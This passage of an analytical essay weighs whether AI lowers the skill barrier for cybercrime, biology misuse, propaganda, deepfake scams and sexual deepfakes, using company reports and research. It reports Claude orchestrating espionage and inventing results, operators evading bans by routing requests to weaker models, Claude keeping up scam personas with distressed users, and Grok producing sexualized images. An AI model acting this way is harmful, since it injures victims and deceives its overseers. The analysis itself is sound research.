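In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built software that let Claude carry out much of an attack by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

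If people would otherwise have done all of that work, Claude's share of 80 to 90% means they got five to ten times as much done for the same effort. That is a large productivity gain for a group that Anthropic called well resourced. Skilled people built and supervised the system, so the gain is not evidence that a novice could have run the campaign. The actual gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check its claims.

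The percentage is also hard to verify. Anthropic inferred it partly from the volume and speed of requests, which at times reached several operations a second. No person works that fast, but ordinary scanning programs do, so speed alone can't show how many of the decisions the model made. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, which security researchers criticised. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded against about one target in six. Anthropic gave no success rate for the group's earlier campaigns, so AI might have raised the rate, or lowered it while allowing the group to try more targets.

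Anthropic warned in 2025 that less experienced groups could potentially do the same. By September 2026 this prediction had some support. Anthropic reported that free software now did much of what the Chinese group's custom system had done, and that several of the offenders it had caught were using such software.

One of its 2026 cases concerns a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole material that included about 140,000 records with information about people's political opinions. The activist also built a website where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. An operation on this scale would normally take a team.

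Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a "low-level" activist into a serious threat. But it does not describe what the activist could do before using AI. The attacks involved custom tools and a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and Claude helped with both. An experienced programmer could have directed that work, and perhaps a persistent beginner could have too. Because the activist's prior skill is unknown, the case is good evidence that one person can now do the work of several, but weaker evidence that AI lowers the skill needed. The newcomer who, according to press reports in June, breached 14 companies with coding agents is a clearer example of a novice.

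Youth is also a poor guide to skill. Another group in the 2026 report spied on foreign governments. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying at a school of computing, and one had already interned at a security company.

### Biology cases without novices

Anthropic has published five biology cases, which are the first from any company as far as it knows. They involve research on dangerous viruses and toxins, mostly in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. All the researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. Much of the research could equally lead to vaccines or painkillers.

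The scientists could already do this kind of work, so these cases concern how much time AI saved them or how much it improved their work. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a more capable model drafted a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. This may have saved weeks of writing, but writing an application is a separate task from producing a virus, and Anthropic did not report how good the draft was.

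These cases are therefore weak evidence about beginners. They are more relevant to trained biologists, and they show that such people want the best models enough to get around their restrictions. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology service, its operator regained access within days and changed the service to send some biology requests to models with weaker safeguards.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who considered the main threat to be a lower barrier for less skilled people and states. Anthropic's five cases include no novices, but this doesn't refute the experts' view, because a beginner who asks an obviously dangerous question may get a refusal and give up, which leaves nothing for a case study. Anthropic also chose cases it found notable, and it says they are not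 evidence of an imminent threat from people using Claude.

The biology report gives some indication of the total, which is rare. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the rest were worrying, and it did not run the same search for people with no scientific training.

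### Propaganda by familiar methods

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns. The Russian one operated in Latin America behind a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's research themselves. The campaign used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

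The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

Neither the Russian nor the Iranian group needed AI to start running influence campaigns. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the claims of success come from those reports, whose writers had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

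OpenAI found that the campaigns' stories in established media appeared to reach more people than their posts from fake accounts. This limits what AI can add, because a chatbot can easily produce a thousand comments, but getting an article published still requires persuading an editor. Anthropic found the same pattern in a French advertising company's network of about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest.

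### Offenders in court

Arrests and trials may not show how much AI lowered the skill barrier, even though police can question the offender and search a computer. In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on a video streaming service with software he had built using ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) calls him a self-taught programmer, so he seems to be a poor example of a novice. The attack relied on a weakness in the service's own system, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026), so it may also have been easier than the number of accounts suggests.

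The same month, police arrested an 18-year-old company employee over an attack on an internet café chain's app that exposed data on 7.24 million users. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) describes an accusation that no court had yet tested.

American courts have sentenced people who used ChatGPT, but for crimes that take little technical skill. A 23-year-old from Nebraska received 121 months in prison for an armed bank robbery he planned with ChatGPT (Agbo, 2026, *23-year-old man jailed 121 months for bank robbery planned with ChatGPT*). In Florida, a former financial analyst received eight years' probation over a plot to kidnap and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI had alerted the FBI (Lopez, 2026, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*).

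A court can convict someone without deciding whether they needed a chatbot to commit the crime, so even a conviction in one of the Japanese cases might leave the effect of AI unclear.

### Rates, comparisons and motives

One real case proves that something is possible and that somebody has tried it. The North Korean workers, for example, are strong evidence that AI can help weak programmers keep a professional job. But the reports don't show how many people tried, so ten successful novices could be ten out of ten or ten out of 10,000. A rise in the number of reported cases could mean more misuse, more customers or better detection.

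These cases also lack a control group. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an offender caused with AI than they would have caused without it, which is close to marginal uplift. But Anthropic can observe only what happened with AI, so an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

The mix of offenders in the reports is also misleading, because both detection and publication affect which cases appear. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, while skilled ones disguise their purpose, so its detectors are likely to catch a larger share of the novices. The company then publishes the most notable and novel cases, which favours skilled offenders. The invented figures below show how much this could distort the mix.

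| | Novices | Skilled people | Novices' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse the model | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Get caught | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Appear in a report | 3 | 5 | 38% |

A reader of these reports would conclude that skilled people were responsible for most misuse, even though novices outnumbered them two to one. With different detection rates, the reports could instead overstate the share of novices.

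Companies can also benefit from publishing misuse cases. When Anthropic published its August 2025 report, Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) judged that the company's openness was winning it credibility with business customers. A dramatic case makes the model look capable and the company look watchful, and Anthropic ended its espionage report by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns public arguments about the company's own industry, so OpenAI has a stake in the subject. But a company might prefer not to publish a case in which its safeguards failed badly. These motives have opposite effects on what companies publish, so readers can't simply discount every claim by the same amount.

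Anthropic reported that Claude had played more than 4,700 fake people on a Chinese studio's dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. Claude occasionally noted in its reasoning that a user was seriously ill or distressed, yet it stayed in character. This admission is more credible because it embarrasses the company. The instructions had looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, far more than a small staff could write, but it could not appear on camera, so the studio hired real people for live video calls.

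## Haotian AI: real-time face swapping sold to scammers

A chatbot can write to a victim for months, but many victims eventually ask for a video call to check that the other person is real. Haotian AI, a business based in Cambodia, sells software that replaces the caller's face with a different one during the call. It is a well-documented example of *deepfake-as-a-service*, a kind of crime-as-a-service that sells synthetic faces, voices or images.

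### Buying a face

The technology news site 404 Media bought a copy of Haotian AI and published its findings in *‘HELLO BOSS’* in May 2026. The reporter describes a Microsoft Teams call with a moving copy of his own face. The Vietnamese anti-fraud organisation ChongLuaDao later published a translation, *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), which follows the purchase step by step.

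The reporter, Joseph Cox, contacted the sellers on Telegram using Google Translate. After weeks of intermittent replies, they asked for screenshots proving that his computer was powerful enough, which meant roughly an expensive gaming PC. A technician then took remote control of a machine owned by the firm GetReal Security, switched off several of its protections and installed everything within minutes.

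The licence cost $1,998 a year and a custom face cost another $498, payable in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Cox sent selfies, and his custom face was ready the same day. The sellers also opened a private support group for him, asked which apps he planned to use and sent instructions for WhatsApp and Zoom.

The software finds the operator's face in each frame from the camera, replaces its features with the target's and cleans up the result. It then passes the altered video to the computer as if it came from an ordinary webcam, so it works with most calling apps. The false face follows the operator's movements, so it can smile or raise an eyebrow on request.

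The face swap worked better on some people than others. It looked stretched and badly placed on Tom Cross, GetReal's head of threat research, who has a different build from Cox and was sitting in a dim hotel room. On Cross's colleague Ian McGrew, it was good enough to startle Cox, even over public Wi-Fi in a Starbucks. McGrew could pinch his cheek and cover his nose without disrupting the swap, but the image warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face.

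Two attempts are too few to give a success rate, and a victim might be easier to fool than Cox, who knew he was looking at a fake. A co-author of a 2025 study told 404 Media that an automatic detector called Xception was right on 89.1% of control samples but classified nearly all of Haotian's samples as genuine. Haotian's quality is still unusual. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes an analysis of 17 face-swapping tools, many of them imperfect and only some convincing in real time.

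### Selling to scam compounds

Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* quotes an advertisement that appeared on Telegram channels for people who run "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer builds a relationship with a victim over weeks or months and then promotes a fake investment. The advertisement offers to fix chats that lack trust: "how could such a beautiful girl lie, right?" Haotian AI denied that it serves fraud when the magazine WIRED investigated it in December 2025, but its advertising makes the denial hard to believe.

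Haotian's support staff also sent Cox a picture of a WhatsApp call that displayed the logo of the Washington, DC police. In April 2026 the company began advertising a tool for passing the selfie checks that verify new customers' identities. A representative replied only "OK" to detailed questions from 404 Media.

Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they hold large numbers of workers, some of them trafficked. Haotian sold to this market through Huione Guarantee, a marketplace on Telegram. According to *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), a report by the French security company TEHTRIS, Huione held a buyer's deposit until the buyer confirmed receiving the software. This let strangers trade without trusting each other. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* describes face-changing tools on sale there alongside stolen personal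 data, social media accounts and money laundering.

Haotian has kept operating despite attempts to disrupt this trade. In May 2025 the US Treasury began designating Huione's parent group a money laundering concern, and the Department of Justice has seized infrastructure used by the group's laundering services. Haotian's official Telegram channel disappeared in December 2025, after WIRED asked Telegram about it. But the wallet that Cox paid had received more than $253,000 since 6 January 2026.

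It isn't clear how much of the market Haotian supplies. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) states that most pig-butchering call centres use it, but ChongLuaDao told 404 Media that compounds also use free programs, software they develop themselves and outside contractors. Rival sellers include Panda AI, Ark Technology AI and Xiaomi Technology AI, which charge similar prices.

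### How many customers $3.9 million represents

The blockchain analysis company Elliptic traced about $3.9 million to Haotian in more than 3,500 payments, an average of about $1,110 each. Another such company, Chainalysis, told 404 Media it had found over $4 million since October 2023. The two totals are close, but the companies may have started from many of the same wallets.

The average payment is little more than half the current price of a yearly licence, so many payments must have been for something other than a full licence at that price. Some were probably for custom faces, and others may have been deposits or instalments, since TEHTRIS found sales split into transfers of $200 or $500. Prices have also changed. TEHTRIS recorded a special offer of about $1,280, and Frank on Fraud listed packages from $1,200 to $9,900.

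The number of customers therefore depends on what one assumes about the payments.

| Assumption | Implied number |
|---|---|
| Every payment came from a different customer | At least 3,500 customers |
| Every customer bought one yearly licence at $1,998 and nothing else | About 1,950 customers |
| Every payment was for a $1,998 licence or a $498 face | About 1,440 licences and 2,060 faces |
| As above, and every customer bought two yearly licences | About 720 customers |

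The licence and face counts in the third row come from solving two equations, with L for licences and F for custom faces:

L + F = 3,500

1,998L + 498F = 3,900,000

An estimate of roughly 700 to 2,000 customers seems reasonable. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026) gives nearly 2,000 buyers. That figure matches $4 million divided by the yearly price, so it doesn't account for renewals or custom faces. The number could be higher if Haotian has unidentified wallets or takes cash from local customers.

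Even if Haotian AI sold 2,000 one-year licences over the 31 months from October 2023 to May 2026, fewer than 800 would have been in use at a time, on average. But one customer may be a compound with hundreds of workers, so many more scammers could rely on the software than bought it.

Haotian earns far less than scammers take. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes how a fake Singaporean prime minister on a Zoom call helped take $3.8 million from one person, almost as much as Elliptic traced to Haotian from all its customers. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) cites Hong Kong police on a single ring that took more than $46 million using AI-made faces. In one investigation of the scam compounds, US authorities seized $700 million in cryptocurrency.

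Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion in transactions, according to the British defence think tank RUSI. Haotian's $4 million would be about 0.013% of that, although the total includes laundered money and many other kinds of trade.

Buyers may gain far more from the software than they pay for it, because free programs and rival sellers hold the price down, so low revenue doesn't mean the software has little effect. The $3.8 million from the Singapore case would buy 1,900 yearly licences. Payment tracing can roughly measure the market for paid face swapping, but we can't tell from it how many frauds would have failed without these tools.

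### Free software and paid support

Cross found several popular AI libraries in Haotian's files, including inswapper, a face-swapping model that anyone can download for free. Its developer, InsightFace, said it released the model for research and that criminal use broke the licence. *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, beSpacific's extract from the 404 Media article, concludes that Haotian is "likely based on open source face swap tools" and that its real value is technical support.

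This is probably right, but finding a free model inside a product doesn't prove that the seller added only support. Haotian advertises a team of hundreds of programmers. That sounds like an exaggeration, but keeping a false face in place while a hand crosses it may have taken some engineering. An expert could test this by setting up a free program on the same computer and asking viewers to compare the two without knowing which was which. If they saw little difference, the case that customers pay mainly for help would be much stronger.

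The free model had not removed the skill barrier for Haotian's customers, so it matters what they paid for. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) states that doctoring video convincingly no longer takes a high level of skill. For many of these customers, that seems to have been true only after someone else installed the software, adjusted it and taught them to use it.

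The price gives a rough idea of how much that help was worth to buyers. At $25 an hour, $1,998 would pay for about 80 hours of a technician's time. A buyer who knew about the free programs must have expected to need more help than that, had nobody suitable to hire, or thought Haotian's version was better. In addition to paying, buyers had to accept the risk of letting strangers with criminal connections take control of a computer.

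The uplift again depends on the baseline. Suppose no scam group could change faces live before AI, 5% could with the free model alone, and 60% can with the model and Haotian's paid support. Compared with having no AI, the model and support together add 60 percentage points. Compared with having the free model alone, Haotian adds 55 points, although its service would be useless without such a model. Evaluators who tested only the model, and had to install it themselves, would measure an uplift of just five points.

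AI may eventually replace the technicians as well. Coding agents can install and repair ordinary software, and the RAND researchers who reran the hacking trial expected chatbots to help novices set up such agents. If Haotian mainly sells installation, its prices should fall as scammers learn to get the same help from an agent. The few known prices have not clearly fallen, but Haotian's packages have changed too much for a fair comparison.

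### Hiring people to wear the faces

Scammers who use face swapping still need a person on camera. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation of recruitment advertisements from compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. The "AI models" in these advertisements are people who video-call victims, often with a swapped face, and the work involves around 100 live calls a day.

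A 12-hour shift with 100 calls leaves about seven minutes per call, without breaks. Many of the calls are therefore probably brief appearances to show that the person exists, while other workers handle the long text conversations. But recruits also have to build relationships with targets over time, according to the security company Bitdefender's summary of WIRED's reporting on the same kind of job.

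The person who makes the calls costs much more than the software. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* mentions models who charge scam bosses as much as $6,000 a month. At that rate, a model making 100 calls a day, 300 days a year, would cost $2.40 per call, compared with about seven cents for a Haotian licence. Most models presumably earn less, but even at $1,000 a month, a model would cost six times as much as the licence.

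These people are still necessary partly because the software changes only the features of the face. Haotian's support staff told Cox that the result would be poor if the stand-in's face shape differed too much from the target's. The stand-in also has to hold a conversation and react at the right moment. Huxiu describes newer video models that can animate a whole person from one photograph, with no one in front of a camera. If these models become reliable, scammers could need far fewer people for calls.

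Scammers can also hire real women for video calls instead of using AI. The same Frank on Fraud article describes an advertisement that offers this service to lone scammers by monthly subscription, in English, Russian or Turkish. Face swapping therefore adds less to a scam with an invented girlfriend than it first appears to, because the scammer could pay someone to take the call. It does let one worker play several women, or match photographs that the victim has already seen.

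Impersonating a real person is different, because few scammers can hire a lookalike. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes romance scammers who used live face swapping to pose as a Dubai prince. In this case and that of Singapore's prime minister, the software provided a likeness that an ordinary hired human model could not. Marginal uplift is probably largest when the victim already knows what the person should look like.

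### The Yahoo Boys' cheaper methods

Scammers were making live deepfake calls before the first payments that Chainalysis traced to Haotian. The Yahoo Boys, loosely connected fraudsters typically based in Nigeria, have used deepfakes since 2022, according to a blog post by the IT company GMAL that cites the criminologist David Maimon.

Two do-it-yourself methods are common. In *The Supply Chain and Modus Operandi of Online Romance Fraudsters*, Maimon describes some scammers who run a face-swapping program on a computer and others who use two phones, one to alter the face and one to film the result for the victim. Scammers can also disguise their voices with voice-changing devices, which Maimon told The Independent cost less than $40.

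The Yahoo Boys seem to give each other the kind of help that Haotian's customers pay for. Maimon found that fraudsters often share lessons and tips in group chats and forums. One well-known Yahoo Boy told 404 Media that deepfakes are "way better now". This is evidence that people can learn live face swapping without a paid service. But researchers only see calls from people who got the method to work, and no one has counted those who tried it and gave up.

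404 Media judged Haotian's software clearly superior to the tools that Nigerian scammers use. How much the better quality matters depends on the victim. Maimon observed that victims on a first video call were often surprised that the person seemed real, and became more attached afterwards. Such a victim may overlook flaws that an employee speaking to a supposed manager would notice, so a free tool and some practice may be enough for romance fraud.

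### Language, persuasion and staffing

Other software has replaced much of the language skill that scammers once needed. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examines two sets of these tools. Working with the Associated Press, Di Girolamo interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and studied the tools' code and the companies behind them. Both sets serve the same kind of compound as Haotian AI, though neither is a face-swapping product.

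KT Smart Translation, one of the products, combines four translation services that cover more than 100 languages. It can translate conversations into Chinese so supervisors can read them. Its role-play chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and stores details the user enters about a profession, so a worker with little education can pose as a specialist. 007TG, a product from the other set, manages conversations on 15 platforms and drafts replies.

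Huxiu reports that Safeer, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. In one month he contacted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, and chatted with more than 100 in a shift. He copied messages into KT and pasted its replies back. Without translation software, he could not have talked to most of these people.

Spoken language seems harder to replace. The advertisement for rented models lists them by language, which suggests that scammers still want someone who speaks the victim's language. TEHTRIS reports that Haotian also offers voice cloning, but a cloned voice doesn't enable an operator who doesn't know Turkish to speak it.

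Di Girolamo's evidence shows what the tools can do, but not how much more money scammers make with them. Where he discusses the tools' effect on victims, he mostly writes that they "may" or "likely" help scammers.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) suggests that AI could take over more of the conversation. It reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds and an experiment comparing an AI agent with human operators. Participants trusted the agent significantly more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. Complying with a request in a study is much easier than handing over one's savings, so the difference may not carry over to a real scam. Still, the result is strong evidence that building trust by text doesn't require a human.

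Scam organisations still rely on large numbers of people. TEHTRIS, which sells automated security products, wrote in March 2025 that voice cloning, deepfakes and chatbots let scammers hold long-term conversations without operators. That claim seems to have been premature at best, since a year later the compounds were advertising for more people to make video calls.

| Part of the scam | What software provides | What people still do |
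|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A different face during a live call | Appear on camera, with a suitable face shape |
| Language | Translation of written messages | Speak to victims on calls |
| Persuasion | Suggested replies and role-play | Decide when to ask for money, and make the calls |
| Staffing | Monitoring of workers' screens and output | Recruit, supervise and often coerce workers |
| Laundering | Little in the tools described here | Move money through accounts and cryptocurrency wallets |

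Maimon describes separate roles for people who plan the scam, recruit workers, talk to victims and move the money. A newcomer can buy some of these services, since Huione's merchants sold laundering and stolen accounts as well as face swapping. But the newcomer has to pay every supplier and avoid being cheated by them. Maimon also found fraudsters who specialise in scamming other fraudsters.

### New scammers or better-equipped ones

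404 Media concludes that technical support has opened live face swapping to criminals with no technical knowledge. Its own purchase supports this, because the technician did almost all the work and the sellers accepted a customer who could not speak Chinese. A lone scammer could now combine a Haotian licence with a rented model and a translation program without understanding how deepfakes work.

It is also possible that Haotian mostly improved one step for organisations that could already run a profitable scam. They had workers, victims and money launderers. Before live face swapping, they could hire a real model for video calls or refuse the calls, and Huxiu notes that scammers used to claim their cameras were broken.

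Suppose 40% of the victims who trust such an organisation's scammers insist on a video call, and the scammers keep only 30% of those by making excuses. They would then keep 72% of all these victims, including the ones who never ask for a call. If face swapping let them keep 80% of those who insist, the total would rise to 92%, which is 28% more victims from the same number of conversations. A beginner with no victims and no way to launder money would gain nothing from the same software.

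The evidence so far suggests that Haotian's customers were more likely existing organisations than new scammers, because it advertised to scam bosses and sold through a marketplace that served scam compounds. Many of these organisations may have had no one who could set up a deepfake, so the service could have lowered the technical barrier for them without creating many new scammers. The sale of models to lone operators is the best sign that the customer base may be changing, though an advertisement isn't evidence that any of them succeeded.

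Payment records could help show whether Haotian's customers were already scammers when they bought the software. If most of the wallets that paid Haotian had already received money from victims, the buyers were mainly established scammers. If most first received victims' money soon after paying, the service probably brought in new scammers. Chainalysis found that Haotian's own wallets dealt heavily with HuionePay and laundering services, but this doesn't show what the customers were doing before the purchase. Payments through an intermediary may hide the buyer's wallet, in which case investigators would need the intermediary's records.

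Haotian's support chats would show what customers couldn't do for themselves, and whether they had previously made video calls with free software or hired models. To estimate the effect on fraud, researchers would also need each scam group's income before and after it bought the software, and the income of similar groups that didn't buy it.

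## Sexual deepfakes: from commissioned work to one-click apps

Sexual deepfakes are synthetic sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague no longer needs a technician to install software or a person to appear on camera, as Haotian AI's customers did. In 2023, people who made convincing deepfakes collected thousands of photographs and learned difficult software. By 2026, a single photograph was enough, and for a short time a mainstream chatbot would make such images for anyone who asked.

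### What a commissioned video took

The earlier stage of sexual deepfake production is unusually well documented. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines MrDeepFakes, the largest public site for sexual deepfakes, using data from October and November 2023. The site held about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, most of them actresses and singers, and the videos had more than 1.5 billion views. Only 1,880 users had uploaded anything, and 657 of them had uploaded over 95% of the videos.

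People who couldn't make a video could order one, and the site's forum had 830 requests that offered payment. Buyers and sellers mostly negotiated in private, but 58 posts mentioned a price. Sellers asked for $87.50 on average. The prices discussed ranged from $1 for a one-minute clip to $1,500 for a complicated film scene, and a moderator warned that nobody could deliver good work for $10 to $50.

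Experienced members recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the victim's face, from many angles and with many expressions. Makers also needed a powerful graphics card and software that was free but hard to use. Half of the threads about making these videos were requests for technical help. Members shared ready-made collections of celebrity faces, but only 8% of requests for new collections led to a link. The need for pictures therefore protected private people much more than celebrities.

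This barrier is easy to exaggerate. A buyer needed money and a willing seller, but no skill. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts made deepfakes fairly easily, though the results looked poor. By 2023, there were already programs that worked from a single picture and failed mainly on difficult scenes. One buyer broke the site's rules by requesting a video of a supposed partner, and reported getting a good one within a week from "just a few photos".

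The website MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and requires platforms to remove them.

### Add-ons that reproduce one person

Much of the skill moved into downloadable add-ons that adjust a general image model to draw one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 model variants labelled as depicting a celebrity on one popular sharing site. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

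Makers could produce a variant from as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes on a good home computer. MrDeepFakes members had recommended at least 3,000 pictures. Anyone who downloads a variant can use it without repeating the maker's work. The variants came from only 2,804 accounts, so each account's work had been downloaded over 5,000 times on average.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many offenders there are, since one person may download hundreds of files, and many variants may never have produced a sexual image. Makers tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that makers hid the variants' purpose to stay within the site's rules. Of the roughly 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

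Taking these files down has had limited effect. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) traced sexual variants that users of an anonymous image board had shared through an archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of them at least once, but all could still be downloaded elsewhere.

### Websites that need one photograph

"Nudify" websites removed the remaining technical work. The customer uploads a picture of a clothed person, and the site returns a fake nude. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 of these sites. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the researchers compared the sites' average price of $0.64 with the $87.50 that sellers had asked on MrDeepFakes, and called the difference "a collapse in barriers".

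Dividing one price by the other gives a 137-fold fall, but this compares a still image with a custom video. Still images were already cheap when commissioned videos were expensive. In their study of cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues recorded the 2023 price list of a seller who charged $1 for a fake nude image, or $75 for 90. It is fairer to compare those prices with what nudify tools charge for a still image. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) gives typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per generation, though it also mentions $1 as a low price for a picture. The first one to five generations are usually free, so someone who wants only one image may not have to pay.

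The Institute, a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, found 181 websites that make sexual images or videos from an uploaded picture. Together they had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, although a person who used three sites was probably counted three times. A quarter of the visits to the top ten sites came from ordinary search results, so people don't need contacts on a criminal forum to find them. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could reach, two checked that users were adults.

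Traffic figures depend heavily on what counts as a nudify site. The Institute's top ten received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The Institute's count also included face-swap, video and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, and many visitors to those sites may have had harmless purposes.

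The trend in use is clearer than the amount of use, and less dramatic than the technology might suggest. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers. If this count and the 2026 count were comparable, the number of sites would have risen fivefold and their visitors by two-thirds. Indicator found growth of only 4% in the six months to October 2025. Much of the fall in the skill barrier for still images had therefore probably happened by the end of 2023.

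### Why people still ask for help

Many people still ask someone else to make sexual deepfakes for them, which is odd if anyone can make them. On the image board that Cui and colleagues studied, users made 16,876 requests for sexual deepfakes over 41 days in early 2026. The researchers could match only 22.6% of the requests to a result. Sixty-one regular makers who posted under a name produced about a fifth of the 24,105 fake images and videos on the board, and one of them produced 780.

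This is partly because people who can make the material themselves have no reason to post a request, so the board over-represents those who can't or won't. The makers also work for free, partly to advertise paid commissions. About a third of the material was video, which takes better hardware and costs roughly 17 times as much to generate as an image. Getting good results for free still takes skill, especially for video, though 17 of the 61 makers are helping to lower that barrier by giving technical advice in their threads.

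Most requests (75%) were for images of non-celebrities. Cui and colleagues conclude that the abuse has moved from famous women to people the requester knows. This is plausible because the technology now makes a private person as easy a target as an actress. But MrDeepFakes banned videos of private people and the image board doesn't, so the difference between the two sites partly reflects their rules. On the same board a year earlier, most victims already seemed to be private individuals, whom requesters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

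### Grok in January 2026

In December 2025 xAI, which owns the social network X, gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit pictures. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply publicly to a woman's photograph with one instruction, and Grok would alter the picture and post the result underneath. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that an offender previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere.

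Use of Grok to make images rose sharply after Elon Musk shared a picture on 31 December that it had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it. Making an image with Grok took as much skill on 31 December as it had the day before, so the fourteenfold rise came mainly from more people learning about it and joining in.

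There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual, and a later estimate from after X had restricted the feature.

| Estimate | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear | About 3 million of 4.6 million (65%) |
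| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it | 1,526 of 50,041 (3%) |

The Center, a campaigning research group, judged 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 (roughly 19,000 to 28,000, accounting only for sampling error). Neither early estimate established whether each person was real or had consented to the image. Some users will have edited photographs of themselves, but the totals are so large that this is unlikely to change the overall conclusion much.

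On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

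### A natural experiment with several flaws

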